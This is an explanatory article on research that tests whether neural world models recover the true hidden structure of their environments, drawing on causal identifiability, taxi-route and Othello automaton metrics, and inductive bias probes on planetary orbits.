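# Experiments that test whether AI world models recover the true structure behind their data

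## What recovering latent structure means, and why good prediction does not prove it

A world model is a learned model of how an environment's state changes. Engineers train one, usually a neural network, on records of the environment such as video frames, sensor readings or sequences of moves. They then use it to predict what comes next, to plan, or to answer questions about actions nobody has tried. Applications include robotics and autonomous driving. Researchers also look for world models inside networks not designed to contain one, especially language models.

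A camera above a billiard table captures pixels, which come from balls with positions, speeds and masses that collide according to fixed laws. These hidden variables, and the rules for how they change and affect one another, are the latent structure of the environment. A network may forecast the next frame well because its internal variables and rules match the real ones, or because it uses a method that works only for the sort of game in its training data. Networks of both kinds score alike on more games of that sort, but their forecasts may differ if one ball is replaced with a heavier one. That difference is serious if a safety case relies on the model's forecast for an action outside its experience.

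Forecasts tend to improve as models grow and data accumulate. The convergence question is whether the same growth also makes learned world models converge to the true latent structure. Answering it requires a standard for what counts as a match and a way to measure learned models against it.

### Which differences count as errors

Hidden variables z produce an observation x. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) defines recovery up to a class of transformations. A network's internal representation recovers z in this sense if a single transformation from the class turns z into the representation for every state that can occur. If the only transformation in the class is the one that leaves z unchanged, the representation must match z exactly.

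A network can recover the true variables without matching them exactly. It can list the billiard balls in a different order, store a temperature in Fahrenheit where the simulator used Celsius, or count leftward motion as positive, because each learned variable still corresponds to one true variable. But allowing every invertible transformation would make the definition trivial. If the picture determines the hidden state, then the picture is itself an invertible transformation of that state, so a network that merely copied its input would satisfy the definition.

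A network may learn linear mixtures of the true variables instead of the variables themselves. Suppose it has two internal variables, one proportional to the sum of a cup's position and a knife's position, the other to the difference. Adding and subtracting these brings both positions back, so the network has lost no information and predicts exactly as well as one that keeps the positions separate. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show when mixing does harm. A robot that has to slide the cup while the knife stays put cannot do so by changing one learned variable, because that variable moves both objects. But a planner that only needs the straight-line distance to a goal gets the same answer in rotated coordinates as in the true ones. Recovery in the strict sense allows the true variables to be relabelled and rescaled, and recovery in the weaker, linear sense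 also allows them to be mixed. Whether linear recovery is enough depends on whether the model will be used to change one true variable while holding the others fixed.

The learned rule for how the state changes has to match the true rule too, once it is translated into the network's coordinates. Suppose the true state z changes from one moment to the next by a matrix A, and the network stores a rotated copy Qz. The correct learned rule is then QAQᵀ, which rotates the stored state back, applies A, and rotates the result again. This matrix may look nothing like A, but it yields the same future for every state.

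Researchers look for this translation in an actual network by fitting a probe, a small model that learns to read a true variable from the network's internal activations. The probe's accuracy, called the readout, is usually reported as an R-squared, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) explains why the probe must be simple, typically linear. A powerful probe could compute the variable itself from any representation that kept the information, so its success would be evidence about the data more than about the network. The paper also recommends running the same simple probe on the raw input for comparison. Counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of some geography, so finding geography inside a language model is weak evidence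 that the network learned it. A variable that a probe can read also may not affect the network's output, so probing studies often alter the activations and check whether the output changes.

Probe accuracy is a structural metric: it scores the match between a model's states, variables or mechanisms and the true ones. A predictive metric scores forecasts on data like the training data. Li and colleagues separate the two with a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. Its predictions are perfect, and there is no model of the game in it. (Trained networks can also come close to perfect next-step prediction without tracking the state.)

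### Two coins

An example with two variables shows why good prediction does not prove that a model has recovered the true structure. Suppose X is a fair coin flip that causes Y, so that Y equals 1 with probability 0.8 when X is 1 and 0.2 when X is 0. In a second world, Y is the fair coin flip and causes X with the same probabilities. Both worlds produce the pairs (1,1) and (0,0) with probability 0.4 each, and the two mismatched pairs with probability 0.1 each. Any record of passive observations is therefore equally likely in both worlds. Even a million pairs would not change the odds between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", and a learner that has settled on the wrong one still predicts Y from X as well as any learner could.

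An intervention can distinguish X causing Y from Y causing X. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, which cuts its link to its usual causes. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) defines this formally as replacing that variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Suppose we set X to 1. If X causes Y, then Y equals 1 with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, setting X doesn't affect Y, which still equals 1 with probability 0.5.

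How many such trials settle the matter? Each one that ends in Y = 1 multiplies the odds for "X causes Y" by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each one that ends in Y = 0 multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If X really does cause Y, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193

per trial, in the natural-logarithm units called nats. Starting from even odds, 100 to 1 takes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, or about 24 trials. (If Y causes X, about 21 trials do the same job in the other direction.) Two dozen experiments accomplish what unlimited watching cannot.

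The latent structure here is not identifiable from passive data. A structure is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would be compatible with only that structure, up to relabelling. Identifiability always depends on what else we assume. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) notes that observational data can sometimes separate such rival graphs if we assume a particular form for the noise or the functions. No such assumption is available for two unrestricted binary variables.

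The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of variables. Emadi considers variables arranged in a family tree, with a fair coin at the root and every other variable copying its parent. Whatever the tree, the passive data are all zeros half the time and all ones the other half. With ten variables, a billion different trees would produce the same data. Setting one variable to 0 also sets all its descendants to 0 and leaves the rest random, so intervening on each variable in turn reveals the whole tree.

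Knowing the effect of every intervention is still not enough to answer every counterfactual question. A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same episode had one thing been different and all the chance events stayed the same. Let X and U be independent fair coins, with U unobserved, and compare two mechanisms for Y. In the first, Y = U, so X has no effect. In the second, Y = X xor U, which means that Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ. Under both mechanisms, X and Y look like two independent fair coins in passive data, and Y is still a fair coin however often you set X to 0 or 1. Now take one episode in which X and Y both came out 1, and ask what Y would have been had X been 0. If Y = U, then U must have been 1, so Y would still have been 1. If Y = X xor U, then U must have been 0, so Y would have been 0. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*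 (2020) retells a version by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which you bet on a coin toss. Your guess either decides whether you win or has no effect, and no number of bets shows which unless you can see the coin.

The first pair of coins has the same problem as the xor case. Suppose X causes Y, and Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X is 1 and 0.2 when X is 0. Y could copy X in 60% of episodes and ignore it in the rest, always being 1 in 20% of episodes and always 0 in the other 20%. Or Y could copy X in 80% of episodes and reverse it in 20%. Both models give the same probabilities under intervention, but a different X would have changed Y in 60% of episodes under the first model and in all of them under the second. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes the whole family of models between these two.

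Observing, intervening and imagining alternatives form a hierarchy of three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved that for almost all causal models, in a precise measure-theoretic sense, data from one level do not determine the answers to every question at the levels above it. A passive forecasting score belongs to the lowest level, observation.

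### Three separate obstacles

A learner can also predict well but miss the structure because of misspecification or inductive bias, not only non-identifiability. All three lead to similar failures but need different fixes.

Non-identifiability comes in degrees, which matters for any model that learns from an agent's behaviour. Suppose the next state is a times the present state plus b times the action, and the agent always chooses an action equal to minus the state. The data then determine only a − b. The pair a = 0.9, b = 0.5 fits exactly as well as a = 0.5, b = 0.1, although an action has five times the effect in the first. Adding some randomness to the agent's choices makes a and b identifiable in principle, but a model can still fit the usual behaviour well and be wrong about other actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that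 if the random part of the action has standard deviation σ, a model can have a small error on the agent's usual behaviour and an error 1/σ² times as large on freely chosen actions, or 100 times as large when σ = 0.1. The proof assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and observations that reveal the full state, and it shows that such a model exists, not that training will find it. The same pattern did appear in the paper's simulations, where forecasts were accurate for habitual actions but had large errors for others, and plans ended far from where the model had predicted.

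Misspecification means that none of the hypotheses a learner can represent is the true one. Bayesian statisticians have long studied this case. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over its hypotheses and updates as data arrive; the updated distribution is the posterior. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the average number of nats per observation by which a hypothesis predicts worse than the truth would (the 0.193 above is an example). Their conditions require the prior to put enough weight near the best hypothesis and limit how complex the class of hypotheses may be. Without these conditions, the posterior may not concentrate in this way. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior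 of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had already shown that the posterior ends up confined to a set that may hold several hypotheses, and gave an example in which it never settles.

"Closest" here means closest in prediction, and the closest hypothesis can have the wrong structure. In the coin example, where X causes Y with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, suppose a learner has two hypotheses. One has the right causal direction but slightly wrong probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. The other says Y causes X, with probabilities that reproduce the passive data perfectly. The first loses about 0.026 nats per passive observation. After a thousand observations, the odds are typically near 150 billion to one in favour of the wrong direction, and they keep growing with more passive data. It would take roughly 150 interventions on X to cancel that lead. Training a neural network on log loss,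 the usual objective, minimises the same divergence, so it can favour the wrong structure in the same way, though the theorems concern Bayesian posteriors.

Training can also miss a true structure that the learner is well able to represent, because of inductive bias, the kind of solution it tends to learn when several fit its data equally well. Zhang, Chen and Chen show this with standard networks of ReLU units, which compute piecewise-linear functions. These networks can fit a polynomial as closely as one likes inside the training range, but the simplest piecewise-linear curve through the data is not the polynomial, and the fit becomes poor outside that range. When they replaced half the units in each layer with ones that compute either x or x², extrapolation improved markedly. They made the same change to a transformer that predicts the motion of thrown and colliding objects. Both versions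 had almost no training error, but the altered one did better on unfamiliar speeds and sizes.

Scale helps with some of these obstacles more than others. A larger model can represent more hypotheses, so it may fix misspecification, but it does not help in the two-coin example. More data of the same kind make a learner more confident in whichever hypothesis already predicts best, while data from interventions or more varied behaviour can change which hypothesis predicts best. It is hard to say without experiments how scale affects inductive bias.

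### What theorems promise

The best-known negative result concerns disentanglement, the attempt to learn from unlabelled data a representation in which each variable corresponds to one factor of the scene, such as an object's shape or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without assumptions about both the learner and the data. If there are two or more independent hidden factors, infinitely many transformations can mix them so that every new variable depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays unchanged.

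The simplest example is a pair of independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables, their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, which are also independent and Gaussian. If the process that draws the images is changed to undo the rotation first, it produces the same images with the same frequencies from the new variables. A learner that sees only the images therefore cannot tell which pair produced them. The proof also covers non-Gaussian factors, provided they are independent.

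Locatello and colleagues added that real data may have structure a well-chosen bias can exploit. But when they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets, the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some of the models were good, but nobody could identify them without the true labels.

Positive results avoid the theorem's conclusion by adding something to the data or the learner. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) adds time, using observations that follow one another in sequence. LeJEPA is a training method that maps each observation to an internal representation, pulls the representations of successive observations together, and forces their overall distribution to be Gaussian. Suppose the hidden variables are Gaussian and each has correlation ρ with its own value a step earlier.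 A linear function of them then also has correlation ρ across the step, while a quadratic one has only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive representations less correlated, so the best achievable representation is the true state up to a rotation. The paper also proves a converse, that among worlds with independent variables and steady, additive noise, this guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones.

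The remaining rotation is the same one as in the Gaussian example, and removing it requires a further assumption. Zheng and colleagues show that it is enough to assume that no two hidden variables affect exactly the same set of observed variables, given a technical condition that rules out exact cancellations.

These guarantees depend on how the data were generated as well as on the method. Klindt and colleagues trained LeJEPA on images of a simulated two-jointed arm. When the joint angles came from a Gaussian random process, the R-squared between the true angles and the representation reached 0.95. When the trajectories came from an agent pursuing goals, with the same arm and rendering, the true angles never explained more than half the variance of the representation. The goal-directed data violated several assumptions at once, so the experiment cannot isolate which violation caused the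 drop.

Zhang, Chen and Chen take a different approach, which relies on many tasks and a preference for simple functions. Their theorem is the closest to the popular hope that large networks trained on everything will find the real variables. They treat all variables as strings of +1s and −1s. Any function of such variables is a sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of variables in its largest product, so z₁ + z₂ has degree 1 and z₁z₂z₃ has degree 3. The learner has to solve many tasks, each a function of the hidden variables, using one shared representation. Among solutions that get every task right, it chooses the one with the lowest total degree.

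This could single out the true variables because the choice of representation affects how hard each task is. For example, a representation could store z₁ and the product z₁z₂ in place of z₁ and z₂ without losing information. A task that asks for z₂ would then be harder, since the learner must multiply the two stored variables, while a task that asks for z₁z₂ would be easier. If tasks are drawn uniformly from all possible functions, these gains and losses cancel and no representation is better than another, a result known as a "no free lunch" theorem. But if the mix of tasks favours, even slightly, functions that are simple in the true variables, then in the limit of infinitely many tasks the best representation contains exactly the true variables, up to order and sign.

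The assumptions deserve a close look, because each is a place where a real network could fall short.

- The observation determines the hidden state completely, and every combination of hidden values can occur.
- There are many tasks. With only one, solving it directly is never more complex than going through the hidden variables, so the bias gives no reason to represent them.
- Some tasks have degree 1, which comes close to giving the learner the hidden variables as targets. The required probability shrinks exponentially as variables are added, and the three conjecture that in many settings it could be zero.
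- The learner really does find the solution of lowest total degree. Earlier work has found a leaning towards low degree in several kinds of network, which is a good deal weaker.
- The architecture's own notion of simplicity agrees with the one that governs the tasks. For some architectures where it does not, they prove that recovery fails.

This theorem is compatible with the impossibility result. Data alone cannot pick out the true variables, but the theorem adds a bias and a set of tasks that together can. Researchers disagree about whether present-day networks and their training data match those conditions closely enough, and no proof will settle that.

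### What a synthetic environment adds

Artificial worlds are useful for these tests because their true hidden variables are known. For a photograph or a paragraph of text, nobody can list those variables, so there is nothing to check a representation against. In a simulator or a board game, the experimenter wrote the rules and can read the state at every step. She can set any variable to any value, including values that would never arise by themselves. She can also save the state and the random seed, change one thing, and run the same episode again, which is impossible in a laboratory. This lets her measure counterfactuals directly, and a single replay with X changed is enough to distinguish Y = U from Y = X xor U. She can also choose what makes the structure hard to recover, by hiding a variable, making the agent's actions predictable, or putting the true law out of the learner's reach.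 The limitation is that she also chose the variables and how visibly they affect the data. In natural data, the variables may be less clearly defined and their effects harder to see.

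## Street maps and board games: does the model track the true state?

Street grids and board games have short rules, and the moves so far determine the state, so they are convenient for testing whether a network trained only on sequences of moves tracks that state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced a structural metric that uses only the network's outputs, without a probe. Several of their networks predicted almost perfectly but scored badly on this metric. Other groups have since used it to compare training methods, and one has examined the internals of the same networks and disputed what the low scores mean.

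### States as sets of permitted futures

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. For driving in a city, the states could be intersections, the symbols could be compass directions, and the table could be the street map. If no street leaves an intersection in a given direction, the table gives a reject state, which the automaton can never leave. A sequence of directions is valid if it never leads to the reject state.

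Someone who has only the directions can tell whether two routes ended in the same state by checking which directions can follow each route. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that in an automaton without redundant states, two states differ exactly when some continuation is valid from one but not the other. Suppose two intersections each have a single exit, to the north, and only one of those exits leads to a corner where a turn east is allowed. The continuation "north, east" distinguishes the intersections because it is valid from only one of them, while "north" alone is valid from both.

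Vafa and colleagues define a model as recovering the automaton if, after every valid history, it can generate exactly the continuations that are valid from the true state. A model meets this definition if it gets the whole set of legal next moves right after every valid history, because a continuation is valid when each of its moves is legal at its turn. Nearly perfect next-move prediction does not guarantee recovery, because the few errors may fall on exactly the moves that distinguish one state from another.

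Their example is a game they call Cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and four in a row doesn't end the game. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that ignores the board and always gives each column probability 1/7 therefore produces only legal moves whenever no column is full. If columns hold 1,000 disks, each can be at any of 1,001 heights, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states. To tell two boards apart, you would have to keep adding disks to a column until it overflowed on one board but not the other, which could take hundreds of moves.

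### Compression and distinction

Write W(q) for the continuations valid from the true state q, and M(s) for those the model accepts after the history s. A \ B means everything in A that is not in B. Take two histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to the states q₁ and q₂. The true boundary, B_W, consists of the shortest continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, so that only the last move makes the difference. The model's boundary, B_M, is the same thing computed from M(s₁) and M(s₂). Two ratios compare them:

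boundary recall = |B_W ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B_W|

boundary precision = |B_M ∩ (W(q₁) \ W(q₂))| / |B_M|

A continuation distinguishes the two states if it is valid after the first history but not after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of continuations the model accepts only after the first history that do distinguish the states.

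The distinction test applies both ratios to pairs of different states. The compression test uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. Such a pair has no true boundary, so any difference in what the model accepts is an error. The pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. A good score on one test means little without a good score on the other. For example, the board-blind Connect-4 model accepts everything after every history, so its compression score would be 1, but its recall is zero for every pair of different boards.

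Real networks give every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if its probability exceeds a threshold ε, normally 0.01. They also cannot list every continuation, so to test compression they sample 30 continuations after one history and check whether the model accepts each move in them after the other history.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The main experiment used the pickup and dropoff points of New York taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. The three datasets contained shortest paths, shortest paths under random simulated traffic, and random walks.

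| Training rides | Tokens | Parameters | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides with 0%, 10% and 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 89 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99%, 8%, 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96%, 3%, 0% |
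| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99%, 100%, 74% |

The legal-turn rates round up to 100%, but no model was perfect. The models were good at the task they were trained for. For origin-destination pairs absent from training, 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the true shortest path. The random-walk model passed the compression test every time when the continuations were one move long, and its score fell to 0.50 only with full-length continuations.

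Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a generated route could not otherwise continue. The map from the random-walk model had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they randomly corrupted valid routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's errors were not like random errors.

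The detour test replaced the model's choice at each turn, with a fixed probability, with another legal turn that still left a valid route to the destination. With detours at 1% of turns, the shortest-path model's success rate fell from 99% to 69%. Rides in its training data average about 38 turns, so only about a third of rides would include a detour. A single detour therefore seems to have made the model fail on most of the rides where one occurred.

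### What coverage contributes

The random-walk model did far better than the other two. It was larger than the shortest-path model and had about 40 times as much data, so that comparison proves little. The noisy-path model is the better control. It had the same architecture as the random-walk model and went through its data five times, processing 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion, and still had the lowest compression score of all. The remaining difference is in the rides themselves. Random walks reach the same intersection by many histories and leave it by every legal exit, while a shortest path usually takes the one exit that leads towards the destination. (The random-walk set also had three times as many different rides, which is part of what coverage means.)

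A perfect predictor of shortest-path rides could get low distinction scores, because it would give almost no probability to a legal turn away from the destination and the test would count that turn as rejected. A low score therefore shows that the model did not learn the street map, but not that it learned its training data badly. The detour test mostly avoids this problem, since the model only has to find some valid way onward from a legal position.

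Changing the training objective has raised compression less than changing the data. Switching from noisy shortest paths to random walks raised it by 0.45. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the shortest-path rides to predict up to eight turns ahead, and tied those predictions to the networks' own later internal states. Compression rose from 0.11 to 0.14, while over 99% of routes were valid before and after. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network on random walks to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Its compression was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for an ordinary network trained for the same six passes through the data, and its success rate under 75% detours was 95%, compared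 with 85%.

### A good map and a poor sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a rather accurate map in the internal activations of the random-walk model, despite its compression score of 0.50. They averaged the activations at each intersection to get its signature. For 99.6% of intersections, matching activations to these signatures identified the current position at least 90% of the time. The activations also encoded the streets. Given the current activations and a legal move, a linear probe predicted the correct next intersection in 89% of cases, including at intersections held out from fitting.

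They also showed that the network uses this map. In 200 test scenes, they replaced the signature of the taxi's true position with that of another intersection one move from the goal. In 93% of cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the goal from the false position, compared with 8% when they inserted the signature of a random intersection.

The failures came from losing track of position. The network stores about 4,500 signatures in about 244 dimensions, so they overlap, and when the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can exceed it. This happened mostly when the ride had lasted at least 60 moves and the goal was still at least 20 moves away. Such states made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides and 5% of those in the map-drawing test, but they accounted for 57% of the illegal moves in that test.

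Intersections with the same exits tend to have similar signatures. A network that confuses two of them will usually still name a legal turn, which helps explain how next-turn accuracy stays near 100% while position tracking slips. (Othello models fine-tuned on new tasks also tend to group states by their legal moves.)

Beckmann and colleagues also looked at 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network had the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. In another experiment, they kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression fell from 0.98 for the nearest goals to 0.17 for the farthest.

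Part of this is due to the number of moves tested. With the farthest goals, each pair is tested on 30 continuations of about 85 moves, or about 2,550 moves in total, and it fails if any one move falls below the threshold. If each move independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, only 8% of pairs would pass. With the nearest goals, where continuations are about 17 moves long, 60% would pass. The score therefore depends both on whether the model merges histories that lead to the same place and on how reliably it performs over a long ride.

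The metric still measures what it is defined to measure, because a model that goes wrong 80 moves later does not accept the right continuations. But a low score is not evidence that the network has no map. Losing track of position also explains only part of the failures. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and detour success from 63% to 72%.

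For the two models trained on shortest paths, the internal evidence is consistent with the behavioural scores. The street probe was right in 24% of cases for the shortest-path model and 12% for the noisy shortest-path model. These figures are low partly because even the current position was hard to read at held-out intersections, but neither model showed anything like the random-walk model's map.

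### Othello, from probes to openings

Before the experiments with taxi rides, researchers tested whether a model could track the state of a board game. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Li's team recovered the board from the model's activations with nonlinear probes. When they edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

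Probes that powerful might have computed the board themselves, but later work found that a linear probe is enough if it labels each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The network's representation was therefore simpler than the first probes suggested, though it didn't use the black-or-white labels the researchers had expected. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven families of language model by comparing board layouts, a method intended to avoid the weaknesses of probing, and again found support for an internal board.

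The list of moves already shows which squares are occupied, so a probe gets those right without tracking colours. Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple inputs already give, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. In *MetaOthello* (2026), networks trained on several versions of the rules at once passed a further editing test. A probe fitted on one version could be used to edit the board in another with nearly the same effect.

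Most of this work used networks trained on synthetic games, in which every move is a random legal one. Vafa and colleagues applied their metric to one of these networks and to another trained on championship games. The usual diagnostics had rated the two about equally, but on the new metric the synthetic-game model scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the championship model scored 0.00 and 0.27. When two openings led to the same board, the championship model almost never accepted the same continuations for both.

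The championship model may have good reason to treat two histories of the same position differently, because real openings can carry information about the players. Strong and weak players may reach the position by different routes and continue differently. A good forecaster should also give a legal blunder very little probability. Neither point explains illegal moves. When random legal moves replaced 10% of moves, the championship model completed only 5% of games legally, while the synthetic-game model stayed at 96% or above at every detour rate. The synthetic set also held 20 million games, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of randomness from that of quantity.

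Even the synthetic-game model gives some probability to illegal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability of such moves, averaged over 1,000 games, and found that it was low early on and rose to 7.1% by move 58. Always taking the model's top choice would seldom produce an illegal move, but sampling from its probabilities would produce them fairly often near the end of a game.

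### The threshold and the known automaton

The acceptance threshold, ε, matters more for some models than for others. For the random-walk taxi model, Vafa and colleagues found compression of 0.16 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at 0.01, 0.79 at 0.0001 and 0.99 at 0.000001. Distinction recall was at least 0.97 at the first three thresholds but fell to 0.11 at the last. They correctly conclude that no threshold makes the model coherent, but it comes fairly close at 0.0001, where distinction precision is also 1.00. Their conclusion is more secure for the shortest-path model, because its distinction recall never exceeded 0.29.

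Compression scores also depend on details of the protocol. Teoh and colleagues reported scores of 0.65 and 0.71 for their networks, but Beckmann and colleagues got 0.52 and 0.56 when they ran the original benchmark code on the same networks. The gap between the two protocols is larger than the gain from the new training method.

The metric also requires a known automaton, because the experimenter must know which histories lead to the same state. No comparable list of states exists for ordinary text or video. Vafa and colleagues applied the metric to large language models by using seating puzzles with three people and three seats, which have few enough possible states to list. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21 because it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that left exactly the same seatings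 open.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, test only whether the move a model chooses is legal. This requires a way to list the legal moves, but neither the threshold nor the automaton. They pit the model against an opponent that plays legal moves but tries to provoke an illegal reply. One of the 24 chess models they tested, trained on ten million random games, chose legal moves over 99.7% of the time on test games. But it made an illegal move in 17% of games when the opponent played the model's own preferred legal moves, and in 97% of games when the opponent picked whichever legal move made an illegal reply most likely.

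Vafa and colleagues' adversarial detours, which force the model's least likely legal move, succeeded in only 52% of games against this chess model, less often than random moves did. Passing their detour test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, including for the Othello model trained on synthetic games. The chess result also limits the lesson from Manhattan, because training on ten million random games did not produce a reliable player. Balogh and Jelasity's test is also incomplete, since a model that knew only one legal move in every position would pass.

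A probe could also read the board from their chess models, but this board information seemed to have little effect on the models' moves. Opponents that tried to confuse the probe caused relatively few illegal moves, and training the network to report the board barely helped. However, the probe read only the final layer, so the network could still have used a board in an earlier layer to choose its move.

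When the routes succeed, whether it matters that a model fails to track the true state depends on who chooses the situations it faces. The shortest-path taxi model would work for a driver who always followed its directions but would be useless to one who missed a turn. A chess model trained on 16 million human games looked comparatively robust at first. The strongest opponent forced an illegal move in just under 40% of games that began from familiar openings, but the figure was 86% when games began after 30 random legal moves by each side.

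## Planetary orbits: do new tasks under the same laws come easily?

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also covers tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict planetary positions and asked whether it had learned the law that explains the orbits or only how to predict them. The taxi experiments had tested networks on the task they were trained for, but here the researchers gave the network new tasks and studied how it learned them.

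In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their relative position, relative velocity and masses. Gravitational force, kinetic energy and the next position are all functions of this state. A network that already represents the state only has to learn the function for the new task, so a little fine-tuning (further training on a few labelled examples) should let it extrapolate correctly. A network that predicts positions in some other way will extrapolate using whatever variables it represents instead.

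### The inductive bias probe

A few labels leave many reasonable ways to extrapolate, so the score on any single new task would mean little. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network on many small random tasks and record which inputs tend to get the same answer, a method they call an inductive bias probe. In the simplest example, an agent on a line with five positions moves left, moves right or stays at each step. The input is a sequence of moves, and the state is the agent's current position.

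1. Flip a coin for each position to label it 0 or 1. All move sequences that end at a position share its label.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new coin flips until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

Two scores summarise the predictions:

R-IB = probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction

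D-IB = 1 − probability that two inputs in different states get the same prediction

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answer to sequences that lead to the same state. It is low if, for example, "right, right" and "right, stay, right" often get different answers. D-IB measures whether the network distinguishes sequences that lead to different states. As with compression and distinction, a network has to do well on both. Even a perfect learner gives two different positions the same answer in half the tasks, because the coin flips for the two positions match half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

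Planets almost never return to exactly the same state, so the orbit version measures how close two predictions are. For inputs x and x′, it uses

I(x, x′) = −(average over tasks of the squared difference between the predictions for x and x′)

Vafa and colleagues compare the network with an oracle baseline, a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same examples. They group pairs of inputs by the oracle's value of I and plot the network's average value of I for each group. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, the points lie on the 45-degree line.

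### Results on the line and on Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues applied the coin-flip version to a transformer, two older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). After training on next moves, every network's top choice was legal more than 99% of the time in both settings. The table gives each score without and with that training.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
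|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Training made every network respect state better on the line, though scores fell as Vafa and colleagues increased the number of positions from two to five. On Othello, training made every network worse at distinguishing boards and didn't help the transformer respect state.

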